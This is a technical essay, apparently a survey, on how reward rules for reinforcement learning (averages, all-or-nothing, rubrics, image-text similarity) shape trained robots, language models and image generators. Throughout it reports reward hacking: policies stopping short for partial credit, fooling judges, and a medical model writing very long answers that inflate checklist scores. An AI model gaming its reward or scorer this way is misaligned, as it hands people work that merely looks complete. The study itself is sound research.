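Suppose a failed attempt to finish the image leaves a score of 0 and a successful one scores 1. Trying then raises the expected score only if the chance of success is higher than the current score. For the image with nine perfect parts and one scored at 0.05, this threshold is 5% under the minimum or the product, 74% under the geometric mean and about 90% under the arithmetic mean. Under a cosine reward, it is 95% in the idealised case where each object has its own direction.

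Effort has the same effect as risk. With ten equally weighted parts, completing the last one adds 0.1 to the reward. A penalty of more than 0.1 for the time or energy it takes therefore makes stopping at nine the better choice, even if success is certain. The same is true if a designer adds a second reward, such as one for attractiveness, and the last part lowers it by more than 0.1.

### Stalling on the easier part

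A policy can also stop short when finishing would earn more, because training doesn't always find the best policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed this for policy gradient methods, which make an output more likely when its reward is above the policy's average. In the simplest version of their model, the policy's preference for an output grows at the rate

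(probability of the output) × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose an untrained policy produces a nine-part image 30% of the time, a complete image 0.1% of the time, and a worthless image the rest of the time. The average reward is about 0.27. The preference for the nine-part image grows at a rate of 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.27) = 0.19, about 260 times as fast as the preference for the complete image. Once nearly every image has nine parts, the average reward is close to 0.9, so a complete image has an advantage of only about 0.1.

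Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. They measure the delay relative to training on a reward that gives the near miss the lowest possible score. The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and outputs that share no features. If raising the probability of the near miss also raises that of the best output, the near miss need not cause a delay. This is probably the case for images that share nine of ten parts, so the theorem may exaggerate the delay for them.

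Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Every prompt in a dataset had the same two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only when the response met both. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. In some of these cases, though, the model learned both quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

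### The cost of rewarding only full success

Take ten independent parts, each of which a policy achieves half the time. All ten succeed together with probability 1/2¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts. The chance that a batch of 24 attempts contains any reward is

1 − (1023/1024)²⁴ ≈ 2.3%

On average, the policy gets a reward about once every 43 batches. Averaging over the parts would give it something to learn from in almost every batch, because the number of parts achieved usually varies by one or two between attempts.

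Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular training method, samples a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If every output scores 0, no output beats the average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If only one of G outputs succeeds, its normalised advantage is √(G − 1), or 4.8 for a group of 24, so a rare success has a large effect.

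The problem shrinks quickly as the policy improves. If it achieves each part 75% of the time, it completes 5.6% of attempts, and three quarters of the batches contain a success. Starting with easier tasks can therefore make partial credit unnecessary. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) takes this approach to train a model on visual Sudoku puzzles, postponing each puzzle until the model has a reasonable chance of solving it. The paper also reports that rewarding partly correct grids reinforced answers that satisfied some constraints locally but were invalid as a whole.

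### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

A designer can reward intermediate steps without making an unfinished job worth more. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how, with a method called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising each state s is, and adds this reward for moving from s to s′:

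F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of T steps, each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the discounted additions sum to

γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state)

The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so if the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, the total shaping reward is the same for every policy, and the best policy stays the best. For the cube and the sphere, Φ could be the share of the five parts achieved. Placing the red cube then earns about 0.4 at once, and knocking it away loses about 0.4. A policy that ends the episode with only the cube placed loses the 0.4 at the last step. If the designer doesn't set the final potentials to 0, the leftover term γᵀΦ(final state) is ordinary partial credit.

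An image-text similarity given as a reward at every step doesn't have this form, because the rewards accumulate instead of cancelling. Suppose γ is 0.99, having nine of ten parts in place gives a reward of 0.9 per step, and finishing gives 1 and ends the episode. Waiting forever with nine parts has a return of 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the best policy never finishes. If the episode continues after success, finishing gives 1 per step and is better in the long run. But suppose adding the last part lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.5 for ten steps, perhaps because the robot's arm blocks the view. The policy loses 4 in total over those steps and gains only 0.1 per step afterwards, so without discounting, the attempt increases the total reward only if more than 40 steps remain after the first ten.

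The similarity score could instead serve as the potential in potential-based reward shaping. Standing still would then earn a slightly negative reward, which removes the incentive to wait. But shaping only preserves the best policy for the reward it supplements, so the designer still needs a separate test for task completion, which cosine similarity alone doesn't provide. Shaping also does little when a scorer can judge only the finished image, since there are no intermediate states to score.

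*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any added reward without this form can change the best policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

### Scores that leave a part out

Shaping can't help if the test of completion ignores part of the goal, such as which side the cube is on. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when an imperfect reward is safe to optimise. They call a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. In their example, a robot can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are equally valuable to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because any change that raises it gains at least one of those rooms and gives up at most the kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because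 it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

An average and an all-or-nothing reward can rank two policies in opposite orders only when outcomes depend on chance. If each policy led to one fixed outcome, the complete job would score highest on both. With chance involved, a policy that always achieves nine of ten parts averages 0.9 and never finishes, while one that finishes half the time and otherwise achieves nothing averages 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies may randomise freely, two rewards that each distinguish between at least some policies are hackable unless they rank all policies identically. For a finite set of policies, safe and informative substitutes do exist, under a condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) has since corrected.

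Hackability is a weak criterion, though, because it requires only that a bad policy change exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that training may never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to actual harm, in which hacking occurs when the trained policy does worse on the true reward than a chosen base policy. By this standard, a policy that stops at nine parts is hacking only if the base policy sometimes completed the task.

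*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes that compete for limited resources, and an agent whose reward covers only some of them. If optimisation converges, it drives every ignored attribute to its minimum. In one example, the person values the sum of four attributes whose squares can total at most 100. Setting each to 5 gives a sum of 20. An agent rewarded for only two of them raises those to about 7.1 each and sets the others to zero, so its own score rises from 10 to 14.1 while the person's falls from 20 to 14.1.

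In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, ignoring part of a goal does harm when that part competes with the rewarded parts. A reward that ignores which side the cube is on is therefore most harmful when the correct side is harder to reach. They also prove that losses can grow without limit, but only if an ignored attribute can become bad enough, and a failed relation in a picture does limited harm. They propose keeping the ignored attributes unchanged or revising the reward regularly during training.

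### All-or-nothing and average rewards compared

The most direct comparisons of the two rewards come from language models. Researchers train these models on checklists, also called rubrics, of requirements that a program or another model can check. Checklists can work well as rewards. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that training on them led to a 5.4% relative increase in how often a 7-billion-parameter model met every constraint on one benchmark.

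Three studies trained the same models with both kinds of reward. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, rewarded programs either for passing all their tests or for the share of tests passed. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, did the same for code and for instructions with several constraints. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, used a language model to judge responses against checklists. The table gives the share of responses that met every requirement after training:

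| Task and model | Study | All-or-nothing reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition-style code, 7B model | Li and colleagues | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Competition-style code, 4B model | Li and colleagues | 46.4% | 44.2% |
| Short Python problems, 0.6B model | Yamashita and colleagues | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Short Python problems, 4B model | Yamashita and colleagues | 66.5% | 66.6% |
| One to five text constraints | Yamashita and colleagues | 56.4% | 57.1% |
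| Maths with constraints, no written reasoning | Yamashita and colleagues | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| Maths with constraints, written reasoning | Yamashita and colleagues | 22.6% | 30.7% |
| Long expert-written instructions | He and colleagues | 58.1% | 53.6% |

Most of these are near ties. The clearest exceptions point in opposite directions, and the *AdvancedIF* result is itself mixed. On single complex requests, training with the average reward lowered the model's score from 60.7% to 49.8%, while training with the all-or-nothing reward raised it to 66.4%. On instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, the average reward did better, with 64.4% against 56.4% for the all-or-nothing reward.

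Li and colleagues looked into why a richer signal helped so little. The share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. A nearly correct program with one small bug may fail many tests, while a brute-force shortcut passes most of them. When no program in a group was fully correct, the partly correct ones also led to conflicting updates that tended to cancel out. A lack of partial scores wasn't the cause, since 47% of the rewards in useful groups lay strictly between 0 and 1. The average reward did speed up learning early in training for one algorithm, but after training on it, the share of problems the models solved within 16 attempts was about two percentage points lower.

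In a small experiment by Yamashita and colleagues, both the all-or-nothing reward and the average reward did poorly. The policy fills three slots in a program that must print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both and otherwise the number itself. The test inputs are the numbers 1 to 60, of which only 33 is a multiple of both. Within 512,000 sampled programs, the all-or-nothing reward never produced a reliably correct policy, and the average reward did so in one run out of five. After 153,600 programs, policies trained on the average reward passed 98% of the tests but had only a 0.03% chance of passing the one for 33. This is probably because the "FizzBuzz" rule has to come first. Changing only the first slot to that rule gains one test but loses several for other multiples of 3 or 11, unless a spare slot already handles them.

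### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

Averages can do more harm when some criteria are much easier than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give medical advice, rewarding it with a weighted sum over a checklist. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of checklist it trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria for whether the response gets the main decision right. The model had learned to write answers four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

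To test whether the sum was to blame, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they combined them:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from a judge that reads the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping criteria recovered about a third of the loss. It also changes which criteria are worth pursuing. If a group's criteria succeed independently, improving one raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that all the others in its group are met. Meeting an easy criterion therefore adds almost nothing when the others are unlikely to be met, while meeting the last missing one adds the group's full weight.

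The gain didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring. After the researchers rewrote the groups and added explicit failure conditions, the score on the physicians' criteria was 36.8 with all-or-nothing credit for each group and 36.3 with four levels of credit. Merging everything into one all-or-nothing group gave 36.9, although in about two thirds of the sampled sets, every answer then received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those sets. The checklist score was slightly lower, at 33.5. The overall score, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls implicit aggregation, did as well as any of these.

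None of the changes brought the model back to 54.1, so the sum can't be the whole explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributed it to what the checklists leave out. Strong judges using the checklists preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without them preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

### Rules between the two extremes

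A simple compromise bases half the reward on the share of parts achieved and gives the other half only for full success. Nine parts out of ten then earn 0.45, as in the DEPICT example. If a failed attempt at the last part loses everything, the policy should attempt it when its chance of success exceeds 45%, compared with 90% under purely proportional credit. If a failure loses only one further part, the threshold falls from 50% to about 8%. Incomplete attempts still earn more for achieving more parts, so the policy has something to learn from.

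He and colleagues tested this compromise and report an overall score of 55.7%, between those of the other two rewards. But its three reported category scores average 52.8%, slightly below the plain average's 53.6%, so the experiment doesn't show that the compromise helps.

Another option is to make only the essential parts strict. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum but sets it to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more are only partly satisfied. A designer could treat "left of" as essential, so that correct colours and shapes can't make up for the wrong position. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts criteria that depend on one another, much as DSG does for questions about images.

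*ScopeIF* (2026) gives graded credit for constraints that a response only partly meets, but caps the total of that credit below the credit for fully meeting one more constraint, so many partly met constraints can't outweigh a fully met one. But a response that meets nine constraints out of ten still earns at least 0.9, so the incentive to stop there is no weaker than under a plain average.

Giving every criterion equal weight doesn't guarantee that each earns equal credit. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge's score for each criterion rises when a response satisfies it, and found that the increase varies widely between criteria. The last part of a ten-part goal may therefore add much less than a tenth of the reward if the judge's score for it is uncertain. Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same average increase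 reduced the share of response sets that one judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because scaling up the scores for a criterion with a small increase also magnifies their noise.

Yamashita and colleagues rank one response above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more, so they need no combined score. In the "FizzBuzz" experiment, this method produced a reliably correct policy in all five runs, using about 100,000 programs. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, it raised the share of fully correct programs to 44.7%, about two points above the average reward. But if each response in a group passes a check that the others fail, the method has no comparison to learn from.

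## Agents trained on image-text rewards

In most of the language-model experiments, each requirement could be checked reliably. An agent trained from images depends on a scorer that may misjudge individual requirements as well as combine them badly. If the agent stops with half a job done, the scorer may have detected the missing part but deducted too little for it (partial credit), or it may not have detected that anything was missing (recognition error). A stricter rule for combining requirements would help with partial credit but not with recognition error.

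### Eight poses for a simulated robot

Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot on one pose at a time, using as the reward CLIP's similarity score between images of the robot and a single sentence. One of the researchers watched 100 episodes for each pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at five of the eight poses: kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, and at standing on one leg and crossing its arms in none.

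Crossed arms and hands on hips are both relations between parts of the body, but that alone doesn't explain why the robot failed to learn them, because the lotus position is also such a relation and the robot learned it. The lotus position changes the robot's whole outline, while a robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing. Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that CLIP can't detect such small differences in pose. They also suspect that standing on one leg is very hard or even impossible in the simulator because the robot's feet are round. If so, the failure to learn that pose isn't evidence about the reward.

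Partial credit may help explain why the robot failed to cross its arms, but it isn't enough on its own. The prompt asked for a robot "standing up, with its arms crossed", so a robot that only stands meets half of the goal. The prompt for raised arms had the same form, yet there the robot both stood and raised its arms. The visibility of the arm position probably matters more. Posing the robot by hand and measuring how much CLIP's score rises when it crosses its arms could settle the question, but the study doesn't report this measurement.

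CLIP also worked better with realistic images. With the simulator's original colours, the robot knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and then a better camera position raised it to 100%. The lower rates were due to recognition error, because the instruction and the way the score combines its parts stayed the same.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant information from the image vector by adding a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and v be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1. The reward becomes

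R = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj(v) + (1 − α) · v − g‖²

Here proj(v) is the point closest to v on the line through b and g, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. At α = 1 the reward depends only on how far the image lies along the line from "a humanoid robot" to the goal.

For kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, especially with smaller CLIP models. It didn't help with the three failed poses, and larger values of α made the results worse. One reason may be that the line runs from "a humanoid robot" to a robot standing with its arms crossed, so it mixes standing with arm crossing. A baseline of "a humanoid robot standing up" would have isolated the arm crossing, but all eight poses used the same baseline.

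On the kneeling task, the three smaller CLIP models led to 0% success and the largest to 100%. The reward's correlation with human labels rose smoothly with model size, so the sudden jump in success came from the training rather than the scorer. Rocamonde and colleagues conclude that the failures reflect known limits of current models, including weak spatial reasoning, and that larger models should overcome most of them. Their evidence for this is one pose, with two training runs per model. Kneeling is also easy to recognise from the robot's outline, whereas larger and newer dual encoders have improved only slightly at telling which part goes with which. Even with larger models, Rocamonde and colleagues expect that the more complex a task is, the greater the risk that a single sentence will fail to specify it.

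### Instructions with steps in order

A single image can't show whether an agent followed an instruction to turn off a machine before repairing it. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied rewards for such instructions in three games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, the agent must collect keys and escape from a series of rooms. In Minigrid it must touch objects in a given order, and in Crafter it must survive and gather materials.

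Each game came with a written walkthrough; the one for *Montezuma's Revenge* had 97 instructions. A reward model measured the similarity between the agent's behaviour and the current instruction, and the agent received that similarity as its reward. One version of the model used only the latest frame, and another used a series of frames. Both used CLIP, which Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on expert play from each game.

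To test whether the scores reflected the order and completeness of the steps, the researchers joined two recordings and their matching instructions. They then swapped the order of the recordings or the instructions, or removed one of them. The altered pairs still got high scores, even though the model had been fine-tuned with similar pairs as wrong examples.

The alterations support different conclusions. A recording of only the first step should score low against a two-step instruction, so a high score means the model rewards incomplete work. A high score for swapped steps means the model ignores order, as a bag-of-words model would. But when the recording shows both steps and the instruction includes only the first, a high score is reasonable because the agent has followed the instruction. The single-frame version cannot detect the order of earlier events.

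None of this shows whether the half-finished recording's fairly high score reflects partial credit or recognition error. A model that recognised both steps perfectly and averaged them would give such a score, but so would a model that couldn't tell the second step from the first.

Agents trained with similarity rewards did worse than agents rewarded only for reaching unfamiliar situations, and even worse than agents that received no extra reward. In Minigrid, agents scored 12.4 and 19.4 with the two similarity rewards, 24.9 with no extra reward, and 55.5 with the novelty reward. These scores are based on how often the agent completed each instruction, so they already give some credit for unfinished walkthroughs.

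The agents received many false positive rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, they received rewards for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, they also often did not receive rewards they had earned, probably because its abstract shapes look so unlike the photographs CLIP learned from.

### False rewards and missing rewards

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding the wrong behaviour does more harm than failing to reward the right behaviour. To test this, they replaced the learned scorer with an artificial one that had access to the true state of the game. One version omitted a share of the correct rewards. Another gave all the correct rewards but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering the same share of the map. Performance fell further with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

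The comparison isn't quite even, because a tenth of the map may contain far more places than there are rewards in a tenth of the instructions. The result therefore depends on how many false rewards count as equivalent to one missing reward. The paper's mathematical argument has a similar gap. It shows that a reward that never overestimates the agent's prospects allows a tighter limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one, but a looser limit doesn't prove that the policy will do worse. This argument replaced an earlier proof, which the later version of the paper marks as deprecated after a reviewer found problems with it.

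A second experiment with artificial rewards comes closest to isolating the effect of partial credit. The agent had to leave through a door in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the reward was based on its true position in the game, so no image recognition was involved. All four agents below also received a novelty reward. Learning speed is measured as the area under the curve of total reward during training.

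| Extra reward | Learning speed | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 100% |
| Each step, only in the right order | 0.61 | 100% |
| Right order, plus small rewards near each target | 0.18 | 73.3% |
| Each step, in any order | 0.05 | 16.7% |

The reward for completing steps in the right order also rewards unfinished work, since the agent gets something for each instruction it completes. It did no harm here, and when used without the novelty reward, it raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. The other two rewards did harm. Small rewards for just being near a target slowed learning even when the agent had to follow the right order, probably because it could get them while falling off a cliff close to the target. Rewarding later steps before the agent had done the earlier ones did the most harm. The agent kept following the final instruction, to walk left to the door, without first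 getting the key that opens it.

The agent stalled on an easy part even though completing every step would have earned the highest total reward. This result comes from a single game with a locked door, and results varied a lot between runs. Still, recognition error can't explain why rewarding steps out of order failed. When an instruction has ordered steps, a step that is useless without an earlier one should earn no reward until the earlier one is done.

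### A one-time reward above a threshold

Another flaw in the original similarity rewards was that an agent could collect the full reward for an instruction without finishing it. The model added up the rewards for each instruction until they reached 2, then moved on to the next one. An agent with a steady similarity of 0.5 could therefore reach that total in four steps.

The repair by Huang and colleagues, called BiMI, pays once per instruction, when the similarity passes a threshold. They set the threshold from a collection of correct recordings, so that about 90% of them pass. They then subtract a term for how often the same instruction had passed during the previous round of training:

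reward = max(pass − frequency, 0)

Here "pass" is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and "frequency" is the share of steps on which the instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed on 30% of steps, climbing it now earns 0.7. If it passed on 90% of steps, the scorer is probably responding to something other than climbing, and the reward falls to 0.1.

Only correct recordings determine the threshold, so it limits how many correct attempts go unrewarded but not how many wrong ones are rewarded. A half-finished attempt that scores as high as a finished one still passes. The one-time reward limits the damage, since the agent can't keep collecting it for the same mistake.

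The results differed widely between games:

| Agent | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, one frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With one-time payment | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| With full repair | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With full repair and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
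| With one-time payment | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| With full repair | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| With full repair and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In Minigrid, the one-time reward accounts for most of the improvement. In Crafter, the frequency term lowered the score, because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking water to survive, and the term treats frequent successes as possibly false. The fixed walkthrough also hurt the agent there, since it didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked.

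The fairest comparison is with novelty alone. The repaired reward and novelty together did more than 50% better in *Montezuma's Revenge*, about the same in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. Because the repair reduces false rewards of every kind, its success in *Montezuma's Revenge* doesn't show whether the false rewards there came from partial credit or recognition error.

Huang and colleagues also mention a different approach, FuRL (2024), which trains a second policy to explore alongside the main one so that the agent depends less on a faulty reward. They concede that rewarding partly correct behaviour can help exploration, as long as the reward doesn't overstate the behaviour's value.

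### How robot reward models label half-finished tasks

By 2026, researchers were training reward models specifically to judge how far a robot had got. Someone then has to decide what a half-finished task is worth. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, use a scale from 1 to 5 for the end of an attempt:

- **1:** nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
- **2:** there is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
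- **3:** there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet.
- **4:** a single minor requirement is missing.
- **5:** every requirement is met.

A major failure lowers the score more than a minor one, so this scale isn't an average. Unfinished work still earns credit, so it isn't a conjunction either. A robot at 4 that risks falling to 1 raises its expected score by trying to reach 5 only if its chance of success is above 75%. Labellers must also judge which requirements are minor. If a robot puts the cube on the wrong side of the sphere, the score depends on whether the labeller treats "left of" as a major requirement.

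Most recordings of robots show successful attempts, so Lee and colleagues made failures out of them by cutting videos short, or by keeping the whole video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. A vision-language model checked the new labels, and people verified those in the test set.

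*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by time instead. In a successful video with T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, whatever the robot has achieved. If the robot spends the first six seconds of a ten-second video reaching for a cup, its progress label reaches 0.6 before it touches the cup. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, every frame gets 0. The pepper in the pot would therefore get 0 under an instruction to put it on a shelf, while the other scale gives it partial credit.

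Many failed attempts have no reliable progress label, so for these attempts Liang and colleagues train the model to choose which of two videos completes the task better. They also play parts of successful videos backwards, with falling progress labels, to teach the model that a robot can undo its work. A separate output predicts whether the task is finished, so the model can reward progress without treating it as success.

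A version of the model trained only on time labels tracked the order of frames in successful videos almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93. But its final scores for successful and failed attempts differed by only 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the comparisons and the failed attempts raised the difference to 0.32. A test that uses only successful videos would have missed the first version's weakness, because a model can pass it by learning what usually happens next. A small difference between successes and failures can reflect partial credit as well as recognition error, since an attempt that fails at the last moment deserves a high progress score.

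Only some later models score partial success. *DenseReward* (2026) trains on synthetic failures to predict progress at every step. Its average error is 0.081, compared with about 0.29 for general vision-language models. *RoboJev* (2026) learns only from labels of success or failure, and its evaluation does not include training a policy.

### What happens when robots train on progress

Lee and colleagues compared progress and success rewards on three simulated tasks. They trained the same vision-language model to predict either success or progress, then used its predictions to improve a policy that had already learned from demonstrations. Policies trained on predicted progress learned almost as fast as those trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on predicted success did significantly worse.

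This comparison separates the effect of withholding partial credit from the effect of recognition error better than most. The true signal gave no reward for partial success and still worked best, so these policies didn't need partial credit. The predicted success signal followed the same all-or-nothing rule, so its worse results must come from recognition error. Progress scores probably helped because they reduced the effect of errors on the reward. Mistaking a near miss for a success changes an all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1, but may raise a progress score only from 4 to 5.

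Partial credit is more useful when the policy starts with no skill. Liang and colleagues found that, on two simulated tasks learned from scratch, policies trained with their progress reward needed a quarter to half as much experience as policies trained with a success reward. Frequent scoring may also have helped, because their model scores every step instead of only the end. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports a similar result on a simulated microwave-opening task, where the end-of-attempt score from RoboReward, the model by Lee and colleagues, worked better than a plain success signal but worse than every method that scored each step.

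On a real robot arm, Lee and colleagues compared RoboReward with a person who gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The gap between RoboReward and the person could come from scoring mistakes or from partial credit, because the person made fewer mistakes and also gave no partial credit. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since 50% and 75% are ten and fifteen successes out of twenty. Having a person score the attempts from 1 to 5 would have shown how much of the gap comes from the scale.

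The benchmark that accompanies RoboReward measures the average distance between predicted and correct scores. RoboReward's error of 0.67 was the lowest of 22 models. A score of 5 means the task is finished, but the benchmark counts confusing a 4 with a 5 the same as confusing a 1 with a 2, so the average error doesn't show how often a model confuses unfinished tasks with finished ones.

When Liang and colleagues trained a real robot with RoboReward, the model often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object. The system then ended the attempt as a success and reinforced the mistake. RoboReward's 1-to-5 scale reserves a 5 for meeting every requirement, so these scores were recognition errors rather than credit the designers intended to give. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer, so with Robometer it usually finished the task rather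 than stopping partway for partial credit.

On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. A vision-language model divided the instruction into stages, and the robot moved on only when the reward model marked the current stage complete. The surrounding program therefore enforced the order, much like the artificial reward that rewarded steps only in the right order. As a result, the experiment doesn't show whether Robometer would give a low score to a robot that did the two stages in the wrong order. The main experiments on both reward models test wrong objects and unfinished tasks, but not steps completed in the wrong order. Playing a video backwards doesn't test this either, because it shows a robot undoing its work rather than, for example, putting the lid on a pot before adding the pepper.

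## Image generators trained on image-text rewards

Image generators, like robots, can exploit partial credit and recognition errors. They can also meet every requirement that the reward covers while losing something it doesn't cover, such as realism. A stricter aggregator reduces only the incentive to exploit partial credit, so it helps to separate three kinds of gaming:

- **Dropping the hard part:** The generator leaves out one requirement and collects partial credit for the rest.
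- **Fooling the judge:** The generator draws something that the judge mistakes for the missing part.
- **Giving up unscored qualities:** The images satisfy the reward but get worse in ways it doesn't measure. The designer has to measure those qualities too, or limit how far the generator can change.

### How a group of images becomes a training signal

Flow-GRPO (2025) adapted GRPO to generators that turn random noise into an image over a series of steps. Tang and colleagues used this method to train FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator. For each prompt, FLUX draws 24 images and a reward model scores them. Each image's advantage is the number of standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. Training increases the probability of the steps that led to images with positive advantages. Normally the starting noise determines the final image, so the training version adds fresh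 noise at each step to give the generator alternatives to learn from.

Under this method, multiplying all the rewards for a prompt by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change the advantages. The average of the parts, the number of parts achieved and the Łukasiewicz rule (wherever it is above 0) therefore all give the same advantages. The logarithm of the product and the logarithm of the geometric mean also give the same advantages as each other.

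The size of the partial credit can also have little effect at the end of training. If 23 images in a group lack only the last part and one is complete, the complete image gets an advantage of 4.8 whether the others earn 0 or 0.9.

Partial credit has more effect when the group is mixed. In a group of 12 worthless images, 11 near misses and one complete image, if near misses earn 0, each has an advantage of −0.2 and the complete image has 4.8. If near misses earn 0.9, each has an advantage of about 1.0 and the complete image has 1.2. Training then mainly teaches the generator to produce near misses. It can still learn to produce complete images later, as long as they keep turning up.

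This calculation assumes that the scorer makes no errors. If near misses score 0.9 on average and the scorer's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring of 23 near misses will typically get about 1.09, more than the complete image. Errors of that size would hardly matter if near misses scored 0 on average.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. When nearly all the images for an easy prompt are good, some good ones get negative advantages because they score below a high average. Tang and colleagues therefore updated FLUX using only the six best and six worst images in each group. This halved the computation for each update but barely changed the final results.

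### GenEval as a reward

GenEval scores each image as either correct or incorrect, but Flow-GRPO adapts it into a reward that gives partial credit. An image gets part of the reward for containing the correct objects, and the rest only if the colour or position is also correct. For example, if the prompt asks for a cube to the left of a sphere, an image with the cube on the right still gets the part for containing both objects.

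GenEval's prompts are short, so this should rarely stop the generator from learning positions. A typical prompt describes a photo of one object to the left of another, and even a generator that ignored "left of" would often place them correctly by chance. Once most images contain both objects, the correctly arranged ones score above the group's average, so training favours them.

Tang and colleagues compared the original FLUX with a version trained on the GenEval reward and a version trained on SpatialScore, their own reward for spatial relations. The table gives scores out of 100 on three outside tests:

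| Test | Original | GenEval reward | SpatialScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, short prompts | 76.9 | 85.1 | 87.5 |
| TIIF-Bench, basic relations, long prompts | 75.8 | 57.7 | 84.5 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, short prompts | 76.6 | 72.6 | 87.5 |
| UniGenBench++, 2D layout, long prompts | 81.9 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
| DPG-Bench, spatial relations | 87.1 | 74.2 | 93.2 |
| DPG-Bench, overall | 82.9 | 57.0 | 85.0 |

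Training on GenEval improved results for some short prompts but made them much worse for long ones. In complex scenes, the generator left out whole objects, such as a tent or a set of candles.

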